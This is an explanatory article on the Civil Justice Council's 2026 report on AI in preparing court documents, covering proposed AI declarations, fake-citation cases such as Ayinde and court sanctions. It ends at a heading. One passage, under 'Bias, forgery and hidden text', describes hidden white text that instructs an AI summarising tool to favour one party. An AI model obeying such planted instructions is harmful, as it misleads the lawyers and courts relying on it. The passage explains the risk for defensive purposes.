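# The Civil Justice Council's 2026 final report on AI in preparing court documents

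## What does the report recommend, and who wrote it?

On 29 October 2026, the Civil Justice Council (CJC), the statutory body that advises on the civil justice system in England and Wales, published its final report on artificial intelligence in preparing court documents. The report covers civil cases, such as disputes over contracts, debts, property and injuries. Judges in these cases work largely from documents the parties supply, and AI tools can now draft all of them. The CJC set up a working group to decide whether the courts need new rules as a result.

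The Civil Justice Council's final report recommends that witnesses of fact, who give evidence of what they saw, heard, did or know, declare that AI did not generate or influence the substance of their statements. Expert witnesses, who give the court opinions within their expertise, would have to declare it if AI had shaped the substance of their reports. Lawyers would make no general declaration about the documents in which they plead and argue a case, but would remain responsible for them under their existing professional duties. A new practice direction, which supplements the court rules and explains how to comply with them, would set out the courts' approach to AI in one place. People who conduct a case without a lawyer were outside the report's remit, and it calls for urgent work on them.

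The report's recommendations are advisory. No rule changed on 29 October, and the proposed declarations bind nobody until the bodies that can change the rules adopt them.

### What the CJC can and cannot do

Parliament established the Civil Justice Council (CJC) under the Civil Procedure Act 1997, as the law firm Spencer West noted in *AI in the Courtroom* (2026). The CJC's web page for the project, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, lists two of the council's statutory functions: keeping the civil justice system under review, and considering how to make it more accessible, fair and efficient. The CJC advises the Lord Chancellor (the government minister responsible for the courts), the judiciary and the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, according to *Consultation opens over AI use in English litigation*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

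The last of those, the rule committee, makes the Civil Procedure Rules (CPR), which govern civil cases in England and Wales. The CJC can recommend rules to the committee but cannot make them, and the committee can change a proposal or decline to adopt it.

The two bodies nevertheless work closely together, and the seniority of the people behind this report may help it gain acceptance. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who chairs the CJC, is Master of the Rolls, the judge who heads civil justice. *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (Legal Futures, 2026) described Sir Colin Birss, who led the working group, as the incoming Master of the Rolls, so he will soon head the system the recommendations are meant to change.

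Professional regulators set standards of conduct and training for lawyers, in court and out of it, whereas the CPR govern the steps parties take in a particular case. The Solicitors Regulation Authority regulates solicitors, the Bar Standards Board regulates barristers, and the Legal Services Board oversees both regulators. A solicitor who cites an invented precedent to a judge may have to answer to both the court and the regulator. The CJC has no authority over the regulators either, which probably explains its mild request that they "should explore the possibility" of joint guidance.

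### The working group and its question

The CJC agreed to form the group at its annual strategy meeting in January 2025. Birss chaired it, and Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, a High Court judge, was deputy chair. Four of the other six members came from the CJC: a solicitor, a barrister, a specialist in digital technology and information, and a lay representative. The Bar Council and the Law Society, which represent barristers and solicitors, supplied one member each. No member was listed as representing expert witnesses or people without lawyers. Lawyers and judges held most of the seats, which is relevant because the proposals would require less of lawyers than of witnesses.

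In its original terms of reference, set out on its project page, the Civil Justice Council asked whether the courts need rules on how legal representatives (solicitors, barristers or other authorised lawyers who act for a party) use AI to prepare documents such as pleadings, witness statements and expert reports. Experts are supposed to write their own reports, so a rule confined to lawyers would have missed the person most likely to use AI on an expert report. By the time the group consulted in February 2026, it was also asking about use by experts, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. It did not widen the question in the same way for litigants in person (parties who conduct a case without a lawyer).

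The group stated its aim in the interim report that opened the consultation, the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026). It wanted the civil courts to take full advantage of AI to lower costs and improve access to justice, while keeping public confidence in the rule of law. It called the new tools a positive development, and none of the final recommendations is meant to discourage lawyers from using them.

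### The documents at issue

The Law Gazette reported that the interim report covered four types of document: statements of case, skeleton arguments and other advocacy documents, witness statements, and experts' reports. These differ in who writes them, who vouches for them and how the judge uses them, and the recommendations closely follow those differences.

An invented dispute shows all four. Mill Lane Foods, a wholesaler, pays Calder Refrigeration £180,000 for a cold store. During a hot week in July, the temperature inside rises to 11°C, and Mill Lane has to throw away £240,000 of stock. It sues Calder for breach of contract. Calder replies that Mill Lane's staff had stacked pallets against the vents.

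Mill Lane's claim and Calder's defence are statements of case, also called pleadings. A solicitor or barrister usually drafts each one from what the client tells them. The client then signs a statement of truth, confirming that they believe the facts in the document are true. A lawyer may sign on the client's behalf, but the statement still refers to the client's belief, not the lawyer's. The judge uses the two documents to see what the parties disagree about. Here both accept that the cold store warmed up, but they dispute the cause. Mill Lane still has to prove its allegations at trial.

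Before the hearing, each side's advocate, usually a barrister, writes a skeleton argument, which outlines the legal case they will put to the judge. It carries the advocate's name and needs no statement of truth, because it consists of argument. Calder's skeleton might argue that a clause in its standard terms limits its liability to the price of the cold store, and cite earlier judgments on similar clauses. If an AI tool had invented one of those judgments (known as a hallucination), Mill Lane's barrister could search for the case and find that it does not exist.

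Mill Lane's warehouse manager, Priya Nair, gives a witness statement about a telephone call in March in which Calder's engineer talked about how the unit would perform in summer. Mill Lane's solicitor would probably interview her and type up the statement for her to sign with a statement of truth. At trial the statement normally stands as her main evidence, and Calder's barrister cross-examines her on it, so small changes of wording can matter a great deal. Suppose Nair told the solicitor that the engineer "thought it should be fine", and a drafting tool changed this to say that he "assured" her the unit would cope. The second version helps Mill Lane much more, and Calder could not look up her original words in a database.

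The fourth document is a report by Owen Hale, a refrigeration engineer whom Mill Lane instructs as its expert. Hale inspects the compressor, studies the temperature logs and concludes that the compressor was too small for the room. He writes and signs the report. Mill Lane pays his fee, but his first duty is to the court. The judge is unlikely to know much about compressors and uses Hale's opinion to settle a technical question, so the judge needs to know that the opinion is really Hale's and how he reached it.

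### The recommendations by subject

Local Government Lawyer reported 15 recommendations. They are listed below by subject, without their numbers, as the legal press presented them.

- Regulators. Responsibility for AI use in court documents should start with legal representatives and their professional regulators. The regulators, including the Legal Services Board, should explore joint guidance and make sure that training requirements cover responsible use of AI. According to Legal Futures, the group had in mind any compulsory ethics training that the regulators may introduce in future as well as the training that exists now.
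- The practice direction. The rule committee should draft a new practice direction that takes a functional, risk-based approach, which means regulating AI by what it did to a document and the risk this creates, whatever the type of tool. The text should consolidate and clarify the courts' existing approach to accuracy, verification and responsibility when lawyers use AI. It should also explain the existing sanctions for misuse and give guidance for particular tasks, such as preparing witness statements.
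- Disclosure. This is the stage at which each party shows the other the relevant documents it holds, and the practice direction should give guidance on using AI there too. That guidance depends on a different working group, which is already considering changes to PD 57AD, the practice direction on disclosure in the Business and Property Courts, where most large commercial disputes go.
- Documents by lawyers. Statements of case, skeleton arguments and other advocacy documents should need no general AI declaration. They should carry the name of the legal representative who takes professional responsibility for them.
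- Witnesses of fact. A witness of fact should declare that no AI tool has "generated or influenced" the substantive content of the statement. In February the group had proposed placing this duty on the lawyers.
- Experts. An amendment to the CPR should require a declaration where AI has generated or influenced the substantive content of an expert's report, with enough information for the other parties and the court to test the evidence. The existing guidance for experts, which dates from 2014, should change to match.
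- Litigants in person. The CJC, working with the rule committee, should consider as a matter of urgency what guidance to give people who use AI to run their own cases. The rule committee should then revise the practice direction as needed, as Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, explained.

Both declarations use the same test, which depends on the phrase "substantive content", meaning what a document says as evidence or argument, as distinct from its spelling, layout or transcription. The group told readers to focus more on the result of using AI than on the use itself or the tool, so the same program could pass or fail the test. If Nair dictates her recollection and software transcribes it, the substance remains hers, but she can no longer honestly sign the declaration if she then asks the software to make her account more convincing.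 Many cases will be harder to judge, and Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* found practitioners worried that even routine preparation and research might count as influence.

The expert's declaration, which Legal Futures called "similar" to the witness's, has the same trigger but the opposite effect. Nair would confirm that AI had not contributed to the substance of her statement. If it had, she would presumably have to give her account again in her own words. Hale could let AI contribute to the substance of his report, provided that he said so and gave enough detail for Calder's lawyers to question him about it. He might, for instance, have used an AI model to find unusual patterns in the temperature logs, and Calder would then want to know how he had checked the output.

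| Document | Who signs or puts their name to it | What they would have to declare about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of case drafted by a lawyer | The party or its legal representative, with the responsible lawyer named | Nothing |
| Skeleton argument or other advocacy document | The advocate | Nothing |
| Witness statement from a witness of fact | The witness | That no AI tool generated or influenced its substantive content |
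| Witness statement that a legal representative prepares and signs, other than as a witness of fact | The legal representative | Nothing |
| Expert report | The expert | Any AI use that generated or influenced its substantive content, with enough detail for others to test the evidence |
| Documents from a litigant in person | The litigant | Undecided, pending further work by the CJC and the rule committee |

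The fourth row needs explaining because lawyers sometimes sign witness statements themselves. If Calder's solicitor signed one to support a request for a later trial date, the solicitor would not have to make an AI declaration. But if the same solicitor had attended the original negotiations and gave evidence about what people said there, they would be a witness of fact and would have to make the declaration like anyone else.

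### What the group declined to recommend

The group considered several stricter measures and decided against them:

- a general duty on legal representatives to declare AI use in statements of case, skeleton arguments or other advocacy documents;
- a general duty on legal representatives to identify the AI tools they have used;
- a requirement that parties ask the court's permission before using AI to prepare their material;
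- a bar on any particular AI tool, even for witness statements;
- new rules for witness statements that legal representatives prepare and sign, unless they give them as witnesses of fact.

Vos described the outcome as a "proportionate, risk-based approach" that keeps professional responsibility in place and adds safeguards only where the courts need them. Most of the new obligations would apply to people giving evidence. The main change for lawyers' own written arguments would be a clearer statement of their existing duties.

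### What happened on publication

The recommendations went to several bodies, which can each move at their own pace. The rule committee is to consider the practice direction and the changes to the Civil Procedure Rules, the regulators are to take up guidance and training for lawyers, and the CJC gave itself the work on litigants in person.

Legal Futures and Local Government Lawyer covered the report on 30 October, the day after it came out. Some articles published in November could mislead readers about what had changed. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026), published on 9 November, reported a speech that Smith had given at a conference for expert witnesses. Smith was encouraging experts to disclose their use of AI straight away, not instructing them to, and a conference speech cannot impose a rule. But Smith also reminded the audience that experts'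 existing duties of independence and transparency apply to work done with AI, and warned that those who fail to mention it may face searching questions in cross-examination. An expert in Hale's position would therefore have good reason to tell Mill Lane's solicitors about any AI use now, before the rule committee starts drafting.

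## What had gone wrong with AI in court documents, and which rules already applied?

Judges in England were finding false AI-generated citations in court documents as early as 2023. Lawyers' professional duties already forbade such citations. In June 2025 the High Court explained those duties, and the penalties for breaking them, in a judgment on two cases, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* and *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. The CJC's working group used that judgment as its main account of the existing law.

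### How an invented case reaches a judge

A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. References to English judgments follow a fixed pattern of names, year, court and number, so a model can easily produce a convincing reference to a case that doesn't exist. Sharp (2025), in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, warned that these tools may also attribute invented quotations to genuine judgments. Those are harder to catch because the case turns up in a search, and someone has to read it to find that the passage is missing.

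A hallucination reaches the judge only if nobody who handles the document checks it. In both 2025 cases, lawyers relied on research that someone else supplied.

### Ayinde: five cases that did not exist

Frederick Ayinde wanted the London Borough of Haringey to house him while it reviewed its decision that he was not in priority need. When it did not, he applied for judicial review, a challenge to the lawfulness of a public body's conduct. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, represented him. Its chief executive, the solicitor Victor Amadigwe, supervised a paralegal on the case, and they instructed Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, to draft the grounds of the claim.

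Forey cited five cases that did not exist. One of them, *El Gendi*, had the reference number of a real judgment about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the Housing Act 1996 "requires" a council to provide accommodation during a review, when the relevant section uses the word "may".

Haringey's solicitor could not find the cases and asked about them on 4 February 2025. The law centre repeatedly asked Forey for copies, but she never supplied them. She drafted a reply to the council in which she called the mistakes "cosmetic errors" and declined to explain them. Amadigwe approved the draft, asking only that "I" and "me" be changed to "we", and the law centre sent it on 5 March.

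The council then applied for an order that the lawyers pay the costs they had wasted, and in the same application asked the court to excuse its own failure to file a detailed defence (Ritchie, 2025, *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey*). At the hearing on 3 April, Forey said that she kept copies of cases in a box and had dragged the *El Gendi* reference into the document from a digital list. Mr Justice Ritchie rejected this explanation because she could not have photocopied a case that did not exist. He could not determine whether Forey had used AI, but found that she had not cared whether the cases were real. He ordered her and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

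The matter then went to two senior judges under the Hamid jurisdiction, the High Court's power to enforce the duties lawyers owe to it. Dame Victoria Sharp, President of the King's Bench Division, gave their judgment on 6 June. Forey still denied using AI tools for her research, but now said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. She could not produce her list of cases because, she said, a senior colleague had advised her to delete it.

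In Sharp's view, either Forey had deliberately included fake cases, or she had used AI and falsely denied it in a signed witness statement. Either would be contempt of court. The judges nevertheless decided against contempt proceedings, partly because the disputed facts would be hard to resolve in that kind of hearing and partly because others might share the blame for Forey's training and supervision. They also considered how junior she was and the public criticism she had already received. Sharp said the decision was not a precedent. The court referred Forey to the Bar Standards Board and Amadigwe to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, and cleared the paralegal of any fault.

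### Al-Haroun: a solicitor who relied on his client's research

Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company over a financing agreement. When Mrs Justice Dias gave the defendants more time to file evidence, he applied to overturn her order. He and his solicitor, Abid Hussain of Primus Solicitors, each filed a witness statement in support.

A judicial assistant listed 45 citations from the statements and correspondence. Eighteen were to cases that did not exist. Many of the genuine cases did not contain the words quoted from them or did not support the point they were cited for. One of the fake decisions was attributed to Dias, the judge considering the application.

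Al-Haroun accepted responsibility. He had used publicly available AI tools, legal search engines and other online sources, and had trusted the results. Hussain admitted that he had relied on this research without checking it. Sharp called it "extraordinary" that a lawyer should depend on the client for the accuracy of legal research. But the court accepted that Hussain had not known the cases were false, because a deliberate attempt to deceive Dias with a fake decision attributed to her was bound to fail. His conduct therefore did not meet the threshold for contempt. Hussain had already reported himself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, and the court also referred him. It did not refer a barrister who had seen the papers and advised against the application, because he had not put the material before the court.

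### The duties the lawyers already had

Existing rules that were not specific to AI covered both cases. The Bar Standards Board's rules rC3 and rC9 forbid barristers from knowingly or recklessly misleading the court, and rC9 also forbids them from drafting a document containing a point they do not consider properly arguable. The Civil Justice Council also cited rC6, which applies the duty not to mislead to particular statements and evidence.

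The Solicitors Regulation Authority's code has similar rules. Solicitors must not mislead the court, including by leaving something out (paragraph 1.4). They may make only properly arguable submissions (2.4), and they must point out relevant cases and legislation they know of that could affect the outcome (2.7).

A lawyer who honestly believes a fake case is real has not knowingly misled anyone, but other duties cover carelessness. Both codes require competent work, and paragraph 3.5 of the solicitors' code makes solicitors accountable for work that others do on their behalf. Sharp also said that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a duty to check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives database of judgments, before using them professionally. This duty also applies when they rely on someone else's AI research, just as they are responsible for a trainee's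 work they rely on. Sharp doubted that asking a chatbot to flag uncertain answers would reduce the risk much.

### What the court can do to a lawyer

Sharp listed seven powers. The choice among them depends on how the false material came before the court, how promptly and truthfully the lawyer explained it, what the lawyer did to limit the damage, how much time and money others lost, and how the response would affect the case itself. In roughly ascending order of severity, the powers are:

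- Public admonition. The judge criticises the lawyer in open court or in a published judgment. Sharp thought that this would be a sufficient response only in exceptional circumstances.
- A costs order. One party has to pay some of another's legal costs, for instance the cost of searching for cases that do not exist. This normally falls on the client.
- A wasted costs order. The lawyer has to pay. The court must find that the lawyer acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently, that this caused unnecessary costs, and that an order would be just. The lawyer must also have a fair chance to respond.
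- Striking out. The court ends a claim or appeal, or removes part of it, without a full hearing. In *Bandla v Solicitors Regulation Authority*, decided shortly before Ayinde, a former solicitor cited 25 cases that did not exist in an appeal against being struck off. Mr Justice Fordham struck out the grounds of appeal as an abuse of the court's process. This power is harder to justify where the client is blameless, as Ayinde appears to have been.
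- Referral to a regulator. Sharp expected this to be appropriate in most cases where a lawyer puts false citations before the court, whether or not AI produced them. The regulator can then examine the lawyer's training and supervision, which the court may have no time to do.
- Contempt proceedings. These are for a lawyer who intended the court to treat false material as genuine, and who knew it was false or did not honestly believe it was true. Negligence is not enough, and the proof must meet the criminal standard. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.
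- Referral to the police. Sharp reserved this for the worst cases, where someone deliberately uses false material to interfere with justice. The offence, perverting the course of justice, carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. One barrister received 12 months for a fake authority in a case that did not involve AI, and the profession later disbarred him.

### False citations since Ayinde

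The *Ayinde* judgment gave later courts a standard to apply. In the County Court case *Ndaryiyumvire v Birmingham City University* (2025), a solicitor facing a wasted costs application said he had not received the papers. The judge referred him to *Ayinde* and adjourned the hearing so he could prepare a response.

False citations kept appearing, including in the work of large, well-resourced organisations. In May 2026, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026), the international firm Pinsent Masons referred itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority after hallucinations in court, in a matter that also involved three of its solicitors. Two months later, LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026) described Crown Prosecution Service submissions to the High Court that cited two fake cases. These examples make it hard to blame the problem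 only on inexperience or a lack of money, which were both part of the explanation in Ayinde.

Regulators have also begun to act. In August, *UK Solicitors Regulation Authority investigates potential AI misuse by solicitors* (Dino, 2026) reported that the regulator was concerned about supervision and confidentiality as well as inaccurate citations. In September, the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal ended a registered foreign lawyer's right to practise over AI-generated material. *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* (Rose, 2026) explained that he had used misleading quotations and citations to defend himself against earlier disciplinary charges. *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations* (Dino, 2026), which appears to cover the same decision, reported that the tribunal was concerned about a repeated failure to verify.

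The best available count comes from Matthew Lee, a barrister who collects UK decisions on the subject. He knew of two or three cases in February 2025. His *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026) appeared on 3 September 2026. By 28 October, the day before the CJC published its final report, his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) recorded 100 entries. The total includes suspected and disputed uses of AI as well as confirmed ones, and some judgments may account for more than one entry. Nobody knows how many false citations go unnoticed, so the total doesn't measure how often lawyers make these mistakes.

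Though provisional, Lee's breakdown helps in judging what the CJC's proposals could achieve. Lawyers or law-firm teams account for 18% of the entries and litigants in person for 64%, with the rest mixed or unclear. Only 23 entries come from the High Court, the County Court and the Court of Appeal, where the Civil Procedure Rules might apply. Most of the others come from tribunals, which have their own procedural rules. Even a very effective practice direction would therefore not address most of the problem Lee has recorded unless the tribunals adopted something similar.

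### What judges expect from lawyers who use AI

The judiciary first issued guidance on AI in December 2023, and replaced it in April 2025 and again in October 2025. The current version is the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025). Its cover is dated 8 October, but Doughty Street Chambers' *Updated Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* dates the update to 31 October. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, complements the guidance and does not replace it.

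The guidance for judges includes a short passage on what to expect from lawyers. Legal representatives are responsible for the accuracy of everything they put before the court. They do not usually need to mention that they used AI if they used it responsibly, although this depends on the context. Until the profession is more familiar with the technology, judges may sometimes need to remind individual lawyers of their duties and ask them to confirm that they have independently checked any research or citations from a chatbot.

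This is close to what the CJC later recommended for statements of case and skeleton arguments. The overlap is unsurprising because Vos and Birss were among the four senior judges named on the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), and Birss was then Lead Judge for Artificial Intelligence.

The guidance also lists signs that AI may have written a document, including unfamiliar cases, American spelling, persuasive prose with obvious errors of substance, and a chatbot's refusal message left in by accident. In Ayinde, Sharp had noticed that the grounds used the American spelling "emphasized", although Forey used the English spelling in her letters. Such signs can justify asking whether AI was used, but they prove very little, and a careful user could easily remove them.

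### Bias, forgery and hidden text

False citations have received most of the attention, but the Civil Justice Council named other risks in its interim report, including bias. A model can reproduce errors and prejudices from its training data, and a lawyer may pass them on to the court without noticing. The Council thought this could be harder to identify than a hallucination, and pointed out that lawyers also have a professional duty not to discriminate unlawfully. Separately, the judicial guidance warned in 2025 that AI models often relied heavily on American and historic law.

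Forged evidence is another risk. AI can produce realistic documents, images and videos, and can help people alter metadata, the hidden record of when and how someone created a file. To illustrate the problem, the group cited *Crypto Open Patent Alliance v Wright* (2024), in which the High Court found that Craig Wright had forged documents to support his claim to have invented Bitcoin. The law already forbids forgery, and the group excluded the deliberate use of AI to create false evidence from its work. Its proposals are mainly about people who use AI carelessly or without understanding its effects.

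The third risk is white text, which is invisible to a human reader but not to a computer. Suppose Calder's side supplied a long document containing a line of white type on a white background, instructing any AI system to describe Calder's case as the stronger one. Mill Lane's solicitor would see a blank space, but a tool summarising the document would process the instruction and might follow it. The group added that white text can create confusion over whether someone has altered a document, and when. A lawyer who inserted such text to influence the court would probably break the duty not to mislead it. The judicial guidance also provides a practical defence, because it requires judges to read the underlying documents themselves.

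### What a new rule could add

A rule that only repeated the ban on false citations would probably change little. The Bar Council, the regulators and the judiciary had all published warnings before Forey and Hussain filed their documents, and Sharp concluded that guidance was not enough on its own. She called for practical measures from regulators and from those who run law firms and barristers' chambers. In future Hamid hearings, the court can ask whether those leaders have taken such measures.

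A duty to declare AI use might not have prevented the fake citations in either case. Forey denied using AI for her research, so she would presumably have declared that she had not. Hussain relied on his client's work and may not have known how Al-Haroun had produced it. Searching for each cited authority before filing would have revealed the fakes in both cases.

A better argument for putting the duty to check in the court rules is that lawyers currently have to piece it together from two codes of conduct, a High Court judgment and guidance addressed to judges. Amadigwe told the court that his law centre had not been in the habit of checking barristers' citations. The CJC's plan to consolidate the existing duties and explain the sanctions would allow a practice direction to state plainly who must check citations. If it did, failing to check them would be much harder to defend.

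New rules could do more where the professional codes do not apply. Witnesses of fact and most experts are not practising lawyers, so neither code binds them, although they have duties to the court under other rules. Their evidence can also be much harder to check than a citation, as with Priya Nair's account of her telephone call.

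## How did the proposals change between the consultation and the final report?

The CJC kept the main distinction it had proposed in February 2026, with new declarations for evidence but none for lawyers' written arguments. The working group changed who would make the declaration about a witness statement and widened what that person would have to confirm. It probably reduced what experts would have to disclose, and it dropped its idea of a rule on asking the court's permission to use AI. It had suggested in February that the CJC might look at litigants in person, and by October it wanted that work done urgently.

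### The February proposals

The interim report of 17 February opened an eight-week consultation, which closed at midnight on 14 April. According to the Civil Justice Council's *CJC consultation cover sheet* (2026), respondents could choose to answer only the questions that interested them.

The group began by asking whether the courts needed procedural rules at all, or whether guidance for lawyers would be enough. It then made separate proposals for each type of document. Statements of case, skeleton arguments, chronologies, lists of issues and agreed case summaries would need no further rules if they carried the name of the lawyer taking professional responsibility. Respondents could instead support a specific declaration of AI use, but the group did not favour it. Its members disagreed about legal research software, because the results can end up in a skeleton argument.

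Witness statements were more complicated, and the Civil Justice Council divided them into three categories:

- Statements not for trial, such as one supporting a request for more time. The group proposed to treat these like lawyers' written arguments, so the name of the responsible lawyer, or perhaps the law firm, would be enough.
- Trial statements covered by PD 57AC, the practice direction on trial witness statements in the Business and Property Courts. A lawyer who helps to prepare one of these already has to sign a certificate.
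- Trial statements in the other civil courts, which come under Part 32 of the Civil Procedure Rules. Part 32 requires no declaration from the lawyer about how the statement was prepared.

For both kinds of trial statement, the proposed declaration would confirm that "AI has not been used for the purposes of generating its content". The group specified that this included "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the witness's evidence". In the invented dispute between Mill Lane and Calder, a tool that changed Priya Nair's "thought it should be fine" to "assured" would strengthen her evidence. The test was strict enough that even a tool that only made her sentences read more smoothly, without changing their meaning, would count as rephrasing it.

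Under the Part 32 proposal, "the relevant legal professional" would make the declaration. The PD 57AC proposal did not name a signatory, but the group's summary referred to declarations by legal representatives. Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements* likewise reported that litigators would have to declare that they had not used AI in preparing trial statements. That description was slightly too broad, since the group would have allowed them to use AI for transcription.

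Experts would have had to explain any use of AI and name the tools, except for "administrative uses", the group's term for tasks such as spelling correction, transcription, accessibility and formatting.

### Where the group stood in mid-2026

The CJC published the outcome of the consultation in July, according to Local Government Lawyer. The group had not yet made its recommendations, but it described its "direction of travel". It supported keeping the current position on lawyers' own drafting, though it had not finalised its views. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* (2026) quoted its aim of "introducing proportionate transparency in relation to expert evidence". The group also intended to recognise the particular challenges that litigants in person posed.

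By July the group had not settled its position on witness statements and was no longer certain that it wanted a declaration, although it had proposed precise wording for one in February. The consultation had revealed concerns that AI tools might "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence", but the group was still considering whether existing safeguards, such as statements of truth and cross-examination, were sufficient. Local Government Lawyer reported that the group was looking for a proportionate and workable approach, and asking whether any form of disclosure would help the administration of justice more than it complicated it.

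These positions suggest that the responses gave the group little reason to change its mind about lawyers' written arguments, and that respondents disagreed about witness statements. This inference rests on the group's later decision to continue its research on witness statements before drafting its recommendations.

The law firm Weightmans wrote in *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* (2026) that the emerging approach should reassure insurers and lawyers who were building AI into their work. This proved right for pleadings and skeleton arguments, but less so for witness statements drafted with AI, because the final report brought back the declaration with wider wording.

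### The two sets of proposals compared

The October column is based on accounts of the final report by Legal Futures, Local Government Lawyer and Carolino. "Not reported" means that none of the three mentioned the point, though the CJC may still have kept it. The last column is an inference from comparing the two versions.

| Subject | February 2026 | October 2026 | Effect on duties |
|---|---|---|---|
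| Statements of case, skeleton arguments and other advocacy documents | No AI declaration if the document names the responsible lawyer | The same | None |
| Trial witness statements | Declaration that nobody used AI to generate the content, including by rephrasing it | Declaration that no AI tool generated or influenced the substantive content | Mostly wider |
| Non-trial witness statements | No AI declaration if the statement names the responsible lawyer, or perhaps the firm | No new rules if a lawyer prepares and signs the statement; a declaration if it comes from a witness of fact | Apparently wider |
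| Who makes the witness declaration | The lawyer | The witness | Narrower for lawyers, wider for witnesses |
| Experts | Explain all AI use except administrative uses | Declare AI use that generated or influenced the substantive content, with enough detail for others to test the evidence | Probably narrower |
| Naming of AI tools | Experts name them; open question for other declarations | No general duty on lawyers; specific duty on experts not reported | Possibly narrower for experts |
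| Machine translation of witness statements | Allow publicly available tools if the party names the tool and others can check the result | Not reported | Unknown |
| Applications for permission to use AI | A rule providing for them "may assist" | No requirement to apply | None |
| Disclosure | No need for disclosure lists to mention AI | Guidance in the practice direction, depending on the review of PD 57AD | No new duty reported |
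| Definition of AI | The term may be clear enough already | Focus on the result of using AI; definition not reported | Unclear |
| Guidance for the profession | A matter for professional bodies | Regulators explore joint guidance; the practice direction also gives guidance | More guidance, no new duty reported |
| Litigants in person | Outside the remit; the CJC may wish to consider a further report | Outside the remit; the CJC and the rule committee consider guidance urgently | None yet |

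### From the lawyer's declaration to the witness's own

All three accounts of the final report described the declaration as one that the witness would make, and none mentioned a matching AI declaration by the lawyer, so the evidence for this change is good. The reasons for it are less clear. Legal Futures quoted the group's aim as "to ensure that the evidence is given in their own words", which is a reason to have a declaration but doesn't explain why the witness should make it instead of the lawyer. The witness may have been chosen because they already sign the statement of truth and are best placed to say whether the account is their own.

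The change affects what the person signing is likely to know. Under the February proposal, Nair's solicitor would have signed the declaration. The solicitor should know whether the firm's drafting software had rewritten her account, but might not know that she had gone over her recollection with a chatbot the night before their interview. Under the October proposal, Nair would sign. She knows about the chatbot but may not know what the firm's software did to her words, so her solicitor would need to tell her before she could honestly make the declaration.

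A solicitor who filed Nair's declaration knowing it was false would still breach the duty not to mislead the court, and the existing certificate under PD 57AC would presumably remain. But in the courts that PD 57AC does not cover, the February proposal would have made lawyers vouch personally for how they had prepared a trial statement, which Part 32 does not require. With the declaration moved to the witness, lawyers in those courts would not have to do so.

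The new version might also extend the declaration to more cases. In February the group's proposal covered only trial statements that a lawyer had helped to prepare. A witness can make a declaration whether or not there is a lawyer, so the new version could in principle cover witnesses called by a litigant in person. The CJC may not intend this, because AI use by litigants in person was outside the group's remit.

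### From "generated" to "generated or influenced"

The February test used the word "generating" but also covered altering and rephrasing. A tool that changed "thought it should be fine" to "assured" would fail both the February test and the October one.

"Influenced" could also cover AI that contributes to the evidence without writing any of it. Suppose Nair's solicitor asks an AI model to suggest interview questions, including "What did the engineer promise you?" Nair had not thought of the conversation as a promise, but she now describes it as one, in her own words. AI has not generated or rephrased any part of her statement, so the solicitor could probably have signed the February declaration, but Nair might not be able to sign the October one. This kind of uncertainty is behind the concern Law360 reported that even routine preparation might count as influence.

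The test also changed. The February version depended on purpose, because it applied to AI used "for the purposes of generating" content. In October the group stressed that its focus was on the result. A witness could therefore fail the new test even if nobody meant AI to affect the evidence.

The October wording may be narrower in one respect, because it refers to "substantive content", whereas the February list covered rephrasing of any kind. If software tidied one of Nair's sentences without changing its meaning, her solicitor could not have signed the February declaration. Under the October wording, Nair could argue that the substance was still hers. The group's aim of preserving the witness's own words counts against that argument, and the rule committee should settle the point when it drafts the text.

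The July statement may help to explain the new verb. The concern that AI might "otherwise influence evidence" had come up in the consultation, and the recommended declaration then used a form of "influence". The responses probably led the group to widen its wording, but none of the three accounts of the final report gave a reason for the change.

The new phrase also replaces several slightly different exceptions that the Civil Justice Council proposed in February. These would have allowed "non-text generating purposes" under PD 57AC, transcription under Part 32, and all administrative uses for experts. Read literally, they would have let a lawyer use AI to correct spelling in a trial statement under PD 57AC, but perhaps not in one under Part 32. A single test based on substantive content avoids this inconsistency, but people will have to decide which content is substantive.

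### Witness statements before trial

The February proposals separated trial statements from all others. According to accounts of the final report, it instead separates statements that lawyers prepare and sign from statements by witnesses of fact. The two distinctions overlap because lawyers often give the statements that courts use before trial.

The February and October proposals lead to different results when an ordinary witness gives evidence early in a case. Suppose Mill Lane asks the court to stop Calder from scrapping the faulty compressor, and Nair makes a statement about where it is. Under the February proposals, her solicitor's name on the statement would have been enough. Under the October ones, she would apparently have to make the declaration herself, because she is a witness of fact. None of the three accounts states whether the CJC kept the distinction between trial and non-trial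 statements. If the CJC did abandon it, this could be one of the larger extensions of the duty, since the duty would apply in cases that settle long before trial.

### Experts and the naming of tools

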